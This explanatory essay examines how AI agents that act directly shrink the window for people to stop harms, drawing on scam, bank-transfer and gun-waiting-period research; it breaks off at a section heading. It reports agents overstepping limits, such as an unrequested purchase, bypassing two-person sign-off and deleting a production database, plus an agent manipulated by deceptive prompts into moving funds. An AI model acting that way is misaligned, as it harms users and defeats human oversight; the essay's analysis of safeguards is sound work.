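# When AI Agents Act Directly: The Lost Time Between a Decision and Its Effect

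## From advice to action: who can stop a harm, and when

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for its user through tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a link to a payment service. A chatbot built on the same model only returns text, and any action is up to the reader. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists "direct action" among four properties that make a system more agentic. A system high on this property acts on its environment itself, while one low on it gives a person information or recommendations to act on. The report's example of a low system is a chatbot that advises a human hacker, which affects the world only through the advice the hacker chooses to follow.

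A person needs time to act on advice, and meanwhile they may change their mind or someone else may step in. An agent can take the same action in seconds, which removes whatever protection the delay gave.

The *window* is the time between a decision to act and the moment when nobody can still prevent its harmful effect. A *stop* is any intervention inside the window that prevents the harm or cuts it short. On the *advice route*, an AI system supplies information and a person carries out the action; on the *direct route*, the agent carries it out through its own tools.

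### One transfer, two routes

Suppose a man gets a call from someone who claims to work in his bank's fraud department. The caller says the man's savings are in danger and he must move them to a "safe account" today. The man asks an AI system what to do.

On the advice route, the chatbot wrongly tells him that banks do this and explains how to raise his transfer limit. No money moves until he logs in, enters the new account, types the amount and confirms, and at any of these steps he may notice that the story makes no sense. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer non-profit. Of those who engaged with the fraudster but kept their money, 71% said that something had felt wrong, by far the most common reason they gave.

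The man may also tell his daughter about the call, or a colleague if the money belongs to a firm. People in the survey who engaged but told nobody were significantly more likely to lose money. Isolation and low income were also associated with losses, so talking to someone may explain only part of the difference.

If he goes to a branch, a teller may ask questions. Among people who engaged, 20% reported that an organisation had intervened or tried to, and 51% of those people lost nothing. Across the whole sample, 30% engaged and lost nothing and 23% engaged and lost money, so about 57% of everyone who engaged lost nothing, slightly more than among those who reported an intervention. This is probably because tellers and cashiers meet the hard cases. DeLiema and colleagues note that these interventions generally come when the customer is about to send the money. We therefore cannot work out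 from the 51% how many people the tellers saved.

After the payer confirms, the bank's software can still hold the payment, and the receiving bank or platform can freeze the account before the fraudster empties it. Finally, the recipient can send the money back, which a fraudster will not do but an honest person who received a mistaken payment might.

If the man has an agent with access to his account, he can repeat the caller's story and tell the agent to move his savings. He may still have doubts before he gives that instruction, but he loses the chance to reconsider while making the transfer himself. He no longer spends minutes at the keyboard or sees the unfamiliar payee on the screen, and the agent reads any warning from the bank in his place. His daughter also has less time to hear about the transfer before the money moves.

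Sometimes an agent takes an action that nobody told it to take. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented AI incidents, describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card. An agent can also bypass a colleague's review. Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes, and the outage that followed lasted about 13 hours.

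| Who could stop the transfer | Advice route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| The person, before giving the instruction | Yes | Yes, unless the agent exceeds the request |
| The person, while carrying it out | Yes | No |
| A relative or colleague | If the person mentions it | Less often, unless the system enforces a second approval |
| Staff at a counter | If the person goes there | No |
| The sending bank's automatic checks | Yes | Yes |
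| The receiving bank or platform | Until the money leaves | Until the money leaves |
| The recipient | If honest | If honest |

The safeguards in the bottom rows survive because they do not depend on whether a person or an agent acted. Toner and colleagues call this the ecosystem layer, which includes payment infrastructure and social media platforms, and they point out that the companies building and selling agents are not the ones who mainly shape it. A bank that delays large payments to new payees delays an agent's payment as well. The teller's row may overstate what agents change, since a customer who banks by phone had given up the teller before agents arrived.

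### Preventing the loss and repairing it

Once the fraudster has withdrawn the money, only recovery is possible. For the victim, this usually means *compensation*, which is a later action, such as a refund, that makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state. Wang and colleagues' taxonomy separates failures to stop a harm from failures to repair it. They coded "no timely intervention" where a failure was visible but people had no meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect, and "no effective repair" where people could not undo or remedy it afterwards.

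Recovering money after a scam is a poor substitute for preventing the loss. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025) surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 markets and found that 30% of those who had lost money to a scam got at least part of it back. In Europe, the figure was 35%. But the alliance's later European survey, summarised in *Three in Four Europeans Hit by Scams* (2026), found that only 16% recovered funds when they reported to a bank and 6% when they reported to the police. The results are hard to reconcile, perhaps because the surveys asked different questions, but in both, most victims remained out of pocket.

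When an AI agent acts directly, people mainly lose chances to prevent a loss. Their odds of recovering the money need not change much, because a bank can refund an agent's transfer as easily as a person's, though the law has not settled whether the bank must do so.

### Are an agent's errors worse than a chatbot's?

Several writers cite this loss as their main reason for not treating agents like chatbots. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call a chatbot's failure informational because the user can notice the mistake and discard the answer before anything outside the conversation changes. They call an agent's failure operational because, by the time anyone reads about it, the agent may already have deleted a record or sent a payment. They add that errors compound, since an agent that makes a wrong assumption at step two acts on it at step three, and that agents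 typically proceed without marking when a person could have objected.

In legal scholarship, *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes agents as linking output to execution, and warns that a stop command a few seconds late may come after the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by Inside Privacy (*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*), likewise warns that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage. Yoshua Bengio, one of the report's chairs, said at a discussion covered by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East (*When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*) that with chatbots "the human is in the loop", whereas agents can work for hours or days.

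The incident record partly supports this. Wang and colleagues found "no timely intervention" in 60 incidents, and in 54 of them the AI system was working with high autonomy. Part of that split follows from their definitions, because the low-autonomy category requires a person to be involved in each contribution the system makes. They also decline to draw conclusions from the relative sizes of their counts, which reflect what journalists and others chose to document. In one of the six low-autonomy cases, Apple's AI notification summaries announced the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place. No agent moved money or deleted anything, but the false statement reached its audience in the same step that produced it, so text can also leave no time to intervene.

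A more general reply is that people often act on advice at once. In the alliance's 2025 survey, 47% of scams went from first to last contact within minutes, 17% took hours, and 31% took a day or longer. In nearly half of them, the man's daughter would have had minutes at best, whether or not an agent was involved. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found users who appeared to send AI-written personal messages word for word, some of whom later said they regretted it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. *The Law of Stop* itself concedes that informational outputs do real harm, and mentions the wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT.

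But people still filter the advice they receive to some extent. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants considered a donation alone or discussed it with a chatbot or another person. The three groups made similar donation decisions, even though participants rated the chatbot as more convincing than the human adviser. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found in a pension experiment that the typical participant who revised a portfolio made only about half of the change the AI recommended. The pension choice was hypothetical, and neither experiment tested people under pressure from a fraudster. Having a person carry out the advice seems to stop some harm, but how much varies a great deal with the situation.

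### A simple model of protection

The argument so far establishes a mechanism but no quantity. A small formula shows what one would have to know:

protection = coverage × P(reaction time < window)

*Coverage* is the chance that someone able to stop the harm is watching and willing to act. *Reaction time* is how long that person takes to notice the problem and act. The second factor is the probability that they do so before the window closes.

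The following numbers are invented. Coverage is 20%, and reaction times follow an exponential distribution with a median of 10 minutes, so half of the remaining watchers react in each ten-minute period. The chance of a reaction within *w* minutes is then 1 − 2^(−*w*/10). For a one-hour window that gives 1 − 2^(−6), or 98.4%, and multiplying by the 20% coverage gives 19.7%. The last column repeats the calculation for slow watchers, with a median of one day.

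| Window | Protection, median reaction 10 minutes | Protection, median reaction one day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 hour | 19.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 minute | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| 9 seconds | 0.2% | 0.001% |

When watchers are fast, cutting the window from a day to an hour barely reduces their chance of stopping a harm, because nearly everyone who was going to react does so within the hour. Their chance falls more when the window is much shorter than that. In one incident that Wang and colleagues record, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for practically any human watcher to stop it.

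The loss of protection also can't exceed the original coverage. If coverage was 20%, removing the delay entirely reduces protection by at most 20 percentage points, and if nobody was watching, it reduces protection by nothing. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who reached the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. The instructions sat in a queue before they ran, which left time to stop them, but nobody saw them until about $106,200 had left the wallet. A longer queue would not have made the funds safer unless someone was checking it.

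The slow column is less reassuring. Shortening the delay from a day to an hour removes nearly all the protection there, and slow reactions are common in scams. Half of the victims in the alliance's European survey realised what had happened only after somebody else intervened or after they had lost money. LSEG Risk Intelligence's *Global Fraud Report 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey, reports that 15% of victims took more than a year to realise. No payment delay that a bank could plausibly impose would help them unless another person or an automatic check caught the fraud first.

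The formula assumes that a person who reacts in time stops the harm, but about half of the people in the survey by DeLiema and colleagues who reported an intervention still lost money. It also treats coverage as fixed, although the direct route may lower coverage as well as shorten the window, since a daughter who never hears about the transfer has no chance to stop it.

Automatic checks, by contrast, can react in milliseconds. When a program inspects each action before it runs, the second factor is close to 1 even for a very fast agent, and protection depends mainly on coverage. For this reason, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitoring before and during an agent's actions, particularly for transfers and deletions. In a preliminary test over 144 scenarios, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's guard blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous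 actions but let through only 75–92% of authorised ones. The direct route can therefore have a safeguard that the advice route never had, if someone installs it.

### Why several checks may be worth little more than one

The man's transfer passed several possible stoppers, and it is tempting to multiply. If he misses half of all scams and a teller misses half, only a quarter should get past both. That holds only if the two fail independently. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the correction in a paper on AI models that write code and other models that check it, and the same algebra covers any two checks. Let *b* and *t* be the probabilities that the first and the second check miss a given case. Averaged over all cases, the probability that both miss is

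E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one check are also hard for the other. This happens even without an adversary. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Fraudsters deliberately make human checks fail together. DeLiema and colleagues report that fraudsters tell their targets to speak to nobody and coach them on how to answer a teller's questions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a script defeats every human check in 40% of cases, and that in the other 60% each check independently misses one case in six. Each check still misses half of all scams, but 41.7% get past two checks, and adding a third of the same kind lowers that only to 40.3%. If all the checks' failures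 were independent, the shares would be 25% and 12.5%.

An AI adviser can add to the problem. Ghanem observes that a person who reads a machine's judgment before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. The man whose chatbot has told him that safe accounts are normal will tell his daughter and the teller the same. The bank does better with a check that doesn't depend on what he says, such as looking at how long the receiving account has existed and who else has recently paid into it.

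## Bank transfers: what fraud checks and payment delays stop

Before the man in the earlier example confirms his transfer to the fraudster, his bank compares the name he typed with the name on the receiving account. This check, called Confirmation of Payee, covers about 99% of transfers over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant payment system, according to the technical report of Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Before the money is sent, the bank's software also scores the payment for fraud risk, for example by checking if he has paid this account before and if the amount is normal for him. If the score is low, the bank sends the money. If it is high, the bank may warn him, ask what the payment is for, refuse it, or hold it while a member of staff phones him.

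Once the sending bank releases the payment, it usually arrives within seconds. The receiving bank must then make the money available immediately. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK payment firms, takes this to mean within two hours in normal cases (*Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, 2024). The receiving bank may wait longer if paying out would break money-laundering law. Fraudsters typically move the money through mule accounts, whose holders let criminals use them, and then withdraw it or buy cryptocurrency.

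If the man realises his mistake, his bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze and return whatever is left of the payment, which is usually little. Frontier Economics found that in the first year of the UK's new refund rules, sending banks recovered 16% of the value of qualifying claims and got something back in 28% of cases.

Before the UK launched Faster Payments in 2008, an ordinary electronic transfer took about three working days, so a fraud victim who had doubts the next morning might still reach the bank in time to stop it. The delay came from batch processing and wasn't designed as a safeguard, and customers were glad to lose it. The law still gave the sending bank until the end of the next business day to pass the money on, but customers came to expect transfers to be immediate. In 2025, Faster Payments carried 80% of the money that British victims sent to fraudsters, though this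 partly reflects how many ordinary transfers use the system.

### What the checks caught in 2025

British banks stop most attempts by thieves to use somebody else's card or account. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which the banking trade association compiles from its members' data, banks prevented £1.68 billion of this unauthorised fraud in 2025. Thieves took another £703.4 million, so banks stopped about 70p of each £1 attempted. Cards account for £1.33 billion of the prevented sum. In online, telephone and mobile banking, which is more relevant to bank transfers, banks stopped £240.2 million and thieves took £104.4 million. The share stopped was also about 70%, up from 65% a year earlier.

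The prevented total may overstate how much fraud the banks stop. A thief whose stolen card fails in one shop can try it in another, and if each blocked attempt counts, the total grows without anyone being safer. Still, thieves stole 27% less money through remote banking than in 2024, although the number of successful cases rose by 11%.

By contrast, losses to *authorised payment fraud*, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money, rose 19% to £576.4 million, and cases rose 7% to 248,070. UK Finance does not publish a figure for the authorised fraud that banks prevented, so nobody can calculate a matching success rate. Victims got back £354.3 million, or 61% of what they lost. Banks recover little money from receiving accounts, so most of this was probably compensation, which leaves the fraudster with the proceeds.

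### When the customer insists

Banks check for unauthorised fraud by looking for signs that someone other than the customer is making the payment, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or spending that is out of character for the customer. When the bank asks, the customer denies having made the payment, which confirms the fraud.

In authorised fraud, the customer uses their own phone and password, so if the bank asks whether they made the payment, they truthfully answer yes. The bank then has to judge whether the customer is wrong about the person they are paying, though the customer may know far more than the bank about the supposed builder, broker or fiancé. The fraudster may also have told the customer what to say to the bank.

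How badly the checks fail depends on the kind of scam. In what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a genuine person or organisation, but the fraudster diverts the money, for instance by sending a false invoice or posing as the victim's bank. A name check or a well-aimed warning can reveal the fraud. In malicious payee fraud, the money goes to the person the victim chose, but the investment or romance is fake. The name check finds no mismatch, and UK Finance observes that customers who trust the payee are likely to go ahead despite any warning.

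| Scam | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Payments per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | £221.5m | +40% | 3.8 |
| Purchase | £118.1m | +20% | 1.5 |
| Advance fee | £58.4m | +65% | 3.5 |
| Posing as bank or police | £55.5m | −18% | 3.2 |
| False invoice | £41.3m | −4% | 1.6 |
| Romance | £39.2m | +23% | 9.7 |
| Posing as another organisation | £36.9m | −1% | 1.7 |
| Posing as a chief executive | £5.6m | −53% | 1.3 |

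The man's "safe account" call belongs to the fourth row. Cases of this type fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025, which UK Finance credits to advertising campaigns and warnings during payment. Some of the fall may be due to criminals moving to scams that work better. Losses from all four kinds of malicious payee fraud reached record levels in 2025 and totalled £437 million, 35% more than the year before.

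Delaying one payment by a few days may achieve little in a romance scam if the victim has trusted the recipient for months. Victims made 9.7 payments on average, most of them presumably before they realised that the relationship was false. The bank could step in at any of these payments, but the average one was only about £640, and fraudsters usually begin with smaller sums. By the time they ask for a large sum, the payee is no longer new and the bank's software has a history of apparently normal payments to compare it with.

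Branch staff can sometimes do better. Under the Banking Protocol, they call the police when they suspect a scam, and UK Finance estimates that this saved customers £58.8 million in 2025. In one case, two customers who had paid a roofing firm £16,000 came back to their branch for another £15,000. The police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers to the bank and were waiting outside in a van. The estimated savings exceed the £35.8 million that victims of authorised fraud sent from branches that year, although the two figures cover slightly different crimes. But branches handled only about 1% of authorised fraud payments.

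### Seventy-two more hours

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for longer. The government's announcement, *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* (2024), explains that a bank previously had to make or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. The new power adds up to 72 hours, so in practice the bank must decide by the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. A payment ordered on a Monday can be held until the end of Friday.

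The bank can delay the payment only if, by the end of the next business day (Tuesday in this example), it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must also need the extra time to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police or the receiving bank. The power covers only sterling payments within the UK and excludes payments that the recipient initiates, such as most card purchases. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) adds that the suspicion needs an objective factual basis. An unusual payment justifies a closer look but is not necessarily suspicious.

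The bank chooses whether to use this delay, whereas a cooling-off right lets a customer cancel without giving a reason. The bank may spend the time trying to talk the customer out of the payment. Firms asked the FCA to make that clear because refusing a payment outright often fails. Customers can send the same money from another bank if they still believe the fraudster.

In the earlier model, the power lengthens the window but doesn't directly increase coverage. It helps only with payments that a person or system flags within the first day or so. Few victims will work out the truth by themselves in four days. Frontier Economics cites data from a firm that represents fraud victims, showing that people took as long as 18 months on average to report an investment scam. The extra days are useful mainly because they give trained staff time to reach the customer and have a proper conversation.

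Nobody seems to know how often banks have used the power to delay payments, or how much fraud it has stopped. In June 2026, an MP asked how many times banks had used it in 2025 and how much fraud this had interrupted. HM Treasury replied in *Payments* (2026) that it does not collect such data. Before the law took effect, the FCA had planned to ask firms for the number and value of delayed payments, the length of the delays and the share of delayed payments that turned out to be legitimate. It intended to start with voluntary, ad hoc requests, and no published count appears to have followed.

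### What honest payers lose

A bank that delays a payment must by law cover any resulting interest and late-payment charges, but it does not have to cover wider losses, such as an investment the customer missed. Business customers feel delays most, according to interviews by Frontier Economics, because a held payment can disrupt wages, supplies or a property purchase. One payment firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Firms did not give Frontier comparable data on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate.

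A Financial Ombudsman Service case shows what a false alarm can involve. Halifax declined a customer's four-figure payment on 26 September 2025 and texted them to ask for a response within 48 hours. It heard nothing and blocked the account on 29 September, then lifted the restrictions later that day after speaking to the customer. Halifax appears to have acted under its ordinary fraud procedures rather than the 72-hour power, but the experience would be much the same for a customer whose payment was delayed under that power.

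Cryptocurrency buyers report far more trouble. Payment Expert's *Locked out* (2026) cites a UK Cryptoasset Business Council survey in which banks blocked or delayed about 40% of crypto transactions. The figure needs caution because the council represents the firms that lose this business. It also does not separate honest payments from scams. However, the ombudsman told Frontier that it received relatively few complaints about delays, and some customers who had first objected to a bank's questions later thanked the bank.

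Banks cannot delay every payment that looks odd, because even an accurate check can hold up far more honest money than fraud. In the first year of the refund rules, about £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments went to the scams that Frontier counted. Suppose a bank adds a check that catches half of this money and wrongly holds only 0.1% of honest payments by value. For each £1 million sent, the check stops £58 of fraud and holds up about £1,000 of honest money, or roughly £17 for every £1 of fraud. That may be worthwhile if most holds last ten minutes, but customers would find it hard to accept if they all lasted four days.

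### What the 2026 evaluation measured

The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees UK payment networks, commissioned an evaluation that Frontier Economics published in July 2026. It covered the publication of banks' fraud figures and a set of refund rules that took effect on 7 October 2024. The rules require payment firms to refund most victims of authorised fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. The 72-hour delay power took effect three weeks after the refund rules and was outside the evaluation's remit, so the findings are not evidence about that power.

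Frontier collected monthly data from firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It compared losses from April to December 2023, before firms began preparing for the final rules, with losses in the rules' first year. It adjusted for a regular summer peak in scams and counted only losses that victims reported within six months. Without that cut-off, the latest months would look better because many victims had not yet noticed their losses. Monthly losses were about 21% lower than before the policy, a reduction of £73 million a year.

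This seems to contradict the 19% rise that UK Finance reported, mainly because the two sources date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while Frontier counts it when the money moves, so an investment scam from 2023 may appear in UK Finance's total for 2025. When Frontier regrouped its data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed. Frontier could not yet tell whether investment scams had become rarer, which is a large gap because they cause more losses than any other type.

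The evaluation is also a before-and-after comparison with no control group, since the rules applied to every firm at once. Frontier's best evidence that the rules caused the fall comes from differences between firms. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. The rules could explain this pattern, since the worst firms had the most to lose from the new liability, but so could some firms having an unusually bad 2023 and then returning to normal. Firms also told Frontier in interviews that the prospect of paying refunds had driven their spending on prevention, so the rules probably caused at least part of the fall.

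Longer holds may also have contributed. One firm's response to the refund rules included new detection models, closer monitoring of incoming money and a system for holding and releasing risky payments. Its losses were around 50% below its forecast, but there is no way to tell how much of the difference came from the holds. The refund rules gave banks a reason to delay payments just as the law allowed longer delays, so the 21% cannot be used even as a rough estimate of what delays achieve.

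Some of the fraud also moved to international transfers, which neither the refund rules nor the delay power cover. Losses on these transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier estimates that the rules cost payment firms an extra £44–56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. If the rules caused the whole rise in international scams, and also a likely fall in scams that victims have yet to report, the result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the rules had a net benefit, because fraud would probably have grown without them.

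### Recalling money that has already gone

American figures on recalls look more hopeful at first. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online fraud and works with banks to freeze stolen transfers. In the cases it took up in 2025, banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that victims had sent, or 58%.

Victims reported total losses of about $20.9 billion that year, so the cases taken up covered less than 6% of the money and the frozen sum was about 3%. The FBI can only attempt a freeze if the victim reports the fraud and the money went to an account that a bank can identify, and there is little point in trying unless some of the money may still be there. These conditions favour victims who noticed quickly. The 58% therefore describes how well a recall works for people who reacted in time. It doesn't apply to the other $19.7 billion, much of which went through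 cryptocurrency or had left the banks long before anyone complained.

The UK's 16% recovery rate is probably a better guide to what an ordinary victim can expect, because it covers all qualifying claims, not just promising ones. The two rates also measure different things, since a bank may freeze money that the victim gets back much later or never.

The time in which a recall can work starts when the payment leaves, so an agent that sends money faster does not shorten it. But the agent may delay when anyone starts looking. A person who types in a payment remembers it, while someone whose agent paid a bill overnight may first see the payment on a monthly statement.

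### When an AI agent starts the payment

The British government wants AI agents to make payments. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), it describes agents that compare products, place orders and complete payments for their users, and it hopes the UK will lead the field. How much protection users keep depends largely on how the agent pays.

If an AI agent pays by bank transfer, checks on the recipient still work, but checks on the payer may be less effective. Some fraud software studies how customers behave in their banking app, since someone taking instructions over the phone may pause in odd places. If an agent enters the payment, the bank loses these clues.

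Open banking already provides a partial test of this. It lets another company start a payment from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent, so it is one obvious way for an agent to pay. One firm told Frontier Economics that it struggled to protect these payments as well as it protected others because it could not see some of the main warning signs. Another contributor to the evaluation counted six to 16 screens in some open-banking payments, several of them warnings. An agent could click through them all without the hesitation the warnings are meant to cause.

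Physical steps are harder to skip. An agent cannot put a card into a reader, so a person has to do it and must at least look at the payment. But when one bank began asking first-time users of open banking to confirm payments this way, the share of customers who completed their payments fell by about 10 percentage points, and most of those who gave up were probably honest. Such steps may become rarer, because the government has committed to removing the detailed authentication rules from legislation so that the FCA can write more flexible ones.

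The 72-hour power should apply to an agent's transfer if the customer authorised it, but only when the bank suspects fraud or dishonesty. If an agent misreads an invoice and pays an honest supplier £9,000 instead of £900, the bank has no right to the extra days. The refund rules would not help either, since they cover people whom a fraudster has deceived. It is less clear whether those rules apply when a fraudster deceives only the agent, for example with instructions hidden on a web page. They refer to someone who deceives "a consumer", a term presumably written with a human being in mind.

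Even when the bank holds the payment, the delay may not help. It is meant to let the bank talk to the customer, so it achieves nothing if the agent answers the bank's message and confirms the payment. Open-banking firms also complained to the FCA that they cannot cancel a payment once the customer's bank has delayed it, and the FCA replied that it had no power to change this. An agent that placed an order through such a firm and discovered its mistake on the second day might therefore be unable to cancel the order through that firm.

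Card payments offer more ways to undo a mistake. The bank that issued the card screens each purchase, and the cardholder can later ask it for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant's bank if the claim meets the card network's rules. Payment companies are also adding spending mandates. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user has allowed the agent to buy. For a purchase the agent will make alone, the user can set conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. The merchant and the payment companies can then check the order against the mandate before any money moves.

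The unrequested egg purchase that Wang and colleagues recorded shows where a mandate would help. Fraud software was unlikely to flag a small order from a real shop. A chargeback might have failed, because the shop had done nothing wrong and the journalist had given the agent access to the card. A mandate that allowed searching but no spending would have stopped the order if the shop or the card issuer refused agent payments that a mandate didn't authorize.

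A mandate protects people from agents that exceed their instructions. It gives much less protection against authorised payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into giving the instructions. The man with the false safe account wants the transfer to happen, so he would sign the mandate himself. His signature would prove that the agent had followed his instructions, and the bank might even use it as evidence against his claim for a refund.

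| Protection | Bank transfer | Card | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm screens the payment | Yes, with fewer clues about the payer | Yes | Only if a service in the chain does so |
| Someone can hold it before it takes effect | Yes, longer if the bank suspects fraud | The issuer can decline it | Only if the wallet or service has a delay |
| The payer can set limits for the agent | If the bank or agent offers them | Yes, with a mandate or card limit | If the wallet enforces them |
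| Someone can reverse it afterwards | Recall, if money remains | Chargeback, if the claim qualifies | Generally only the recipient |
| A firm must compensate the victim | For most domestic scams in the UK | For most unauthorised payments | Usually not |

Blockchains remove the most checks and delays. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain together, and once they have confirmed a payment, no bank can recall the money. Some companies that issue stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them at a particular address. But they have to learn of the theft before the thief exchanges the tokens for something else. The UK does not yet regulate stablecoins as a means of payment, though the government intends to do so for those issued under its new rules.

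When the crypto trading agent in the previous section was attacked, there was no bank to call once the money had left the wallet. If someone funds an agent's wallet from a bank account, the last institution with both the power and a reason to intervene is often the bank that handles the first transfer to a crypto exchange. The customer is usually moving money to an account in their own name at that point, and the agent has not yet decided where to send it.

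## Waiting periods and second thoughts: how often people change their minds

Holding a payment may not change the mind of a customer who has trusted a fraudster for months. Delays do change what people do in other settings, and researchers have tried to measure by how much.

People reconsider for at least three reasons. An impulse such as anger may fade, new information may arrive (such as a lower price elsewhere), or a prompt may make someone look again at what they are about to do. An impulse may take hours or days to fade, whereas a second look takes seconds. An agent that acts at once can therefore leave no time for an impulse to fade but still prompt the person to look again first.

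### Waiting for a handgun

Some US states make handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before they receive the gun. These laws come fairly close to isolating the effect of delay, because a waiting period does not change who may own a gun. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, collected every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia, had a waiting period at some point.

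They compared changes in gun deaths in states that altered their law with changes in other states over the same years. Their model for the death rate *r* in a given state and year is

ln(*r*) = *α* + *λ* + *βW* + *γB* + *δX* + *ε*

Here *α* accounts for lasting differences between states and *λ* for changes that affect the whole country. *W* is 1 if the state has a waiting period and 0 otherwise, and *B* is defined the same way for background checks. *X* stands for other factors such as poverty, income and alcohol consumption, and *ε* is the variation the model doesn't explain. For gun homicides, *β* is −0.186. Since e^(−0.186) is 0.83, states with a waiting period had about 17% fewer gun homicides than the model would predict without one. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 5% to 28%. Gun suicides were 7–11% lower.

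But states choose their own laws, and a state that adopts a waiting period may also be changing its policing. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that from February 1994 required background checks on handguns bought from dealers and a five-day wait to carry them out. Nineteen states got a new waiting period, while the others already had one or could run the checks instantly. The federal wait ended in November 1998, when a national instant check replaced it. The estimated reductions were again 17% for gun homicides and 6% for gun suicides.

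The second test also gives a figure of 17%, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the simplest version of the comparison, gun homicides fell by about 10%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The estimate rises to 17% only when the model estimates the effect of background checks separately. This is reasonable, since the Act introduced the checks and the waiting period together, but it relies on a small group of states that got the checks without the full wait.

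The suicide result is weaker still. When Luca and colleagues allowed each state its own long-term trend and included all their controls, the estimated fall in gun suicides shrank to about 1%, again indistinguishable from zero, and total suicides did not fall. The homicide estimate shrank to about 12% with the same adjustments but remained statistically significant. Homicides by other means did not rise to offset the decline.

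The crime researcher Philip Cook, an outside expert, graded the evidence "a B or B-plus" in Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives*. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), a review from the US research organisation RAND, found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides.

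Later work has challenged the method more than the direction of the effect. Donohue, Cai and Ravi argue in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* that the usual regression may have inflated earlier estimates. When states adopt a law in different years, the regression partly compares new adopters with earlier ones, which can distort the estimate if the law's effect varies. They instead compare each group of adopters separately with suitable states, then pool the results. They still find that delays reduce firearm suicides among adults, mostly because of a 6.1% fall among people aged 21 to 34.

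In a recent discussion paper, Hadah and Compta estimate that firearm suicides fell by 12% overall, with the steepest declines among older people (40% for those over 55). They also report a 37% fall among white people, who account for most firearm suicides in the United States. It is hard to see how the overall fall could be as low as 12% unless other groups' rates rose. The two papers' findings on age differ so much that neither is a safe guide to which people act on impulse.

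None of these percentages is the share of buyers who change their minds. The homicide rate includes killings with guns that the killer had owned for years or never bought from a dealer, and a waiting period can do little about those. If the law could have delayed the killer's purchase in a third of homicides, it would have to prevent half of those to reduce the total by 17%. That seems like a lot, which is a reason to suspect that the true figure is towards the lower end of the range, or that waiting periods also work in some less direct way.

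People who have to wait for a gun may never buy it. *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2018) studied a six-month surge in demand for guns across the United States that began in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states that prevented immediate purchase, and homicide rates there were 3% lower than in states with instant access. A buyer with a stable reason for wanting a gun should still want it a week later, so the smaller rise in sales suggests some of the demand was fleeting. The 3% covers all homicides during one surge, which may be why it is so much smaller than the estimate by Luca and colleagues.

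The best explanation for these results is probably that the buyer's impulse fades, but it isn't the only one. Luca and colleagues point out that anger tends to pass, and cite research by Card and Dahl in which domestic violence rose 10% after the local American football team unexpectedly lost. They also note that the opportunity for violence may disappear during the wait. A relative might find out, or the intended victim might leave. We can't tell from the death figures how often buyers changed their minds and how often they lost the opportunity.

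### The right to cancel a sale

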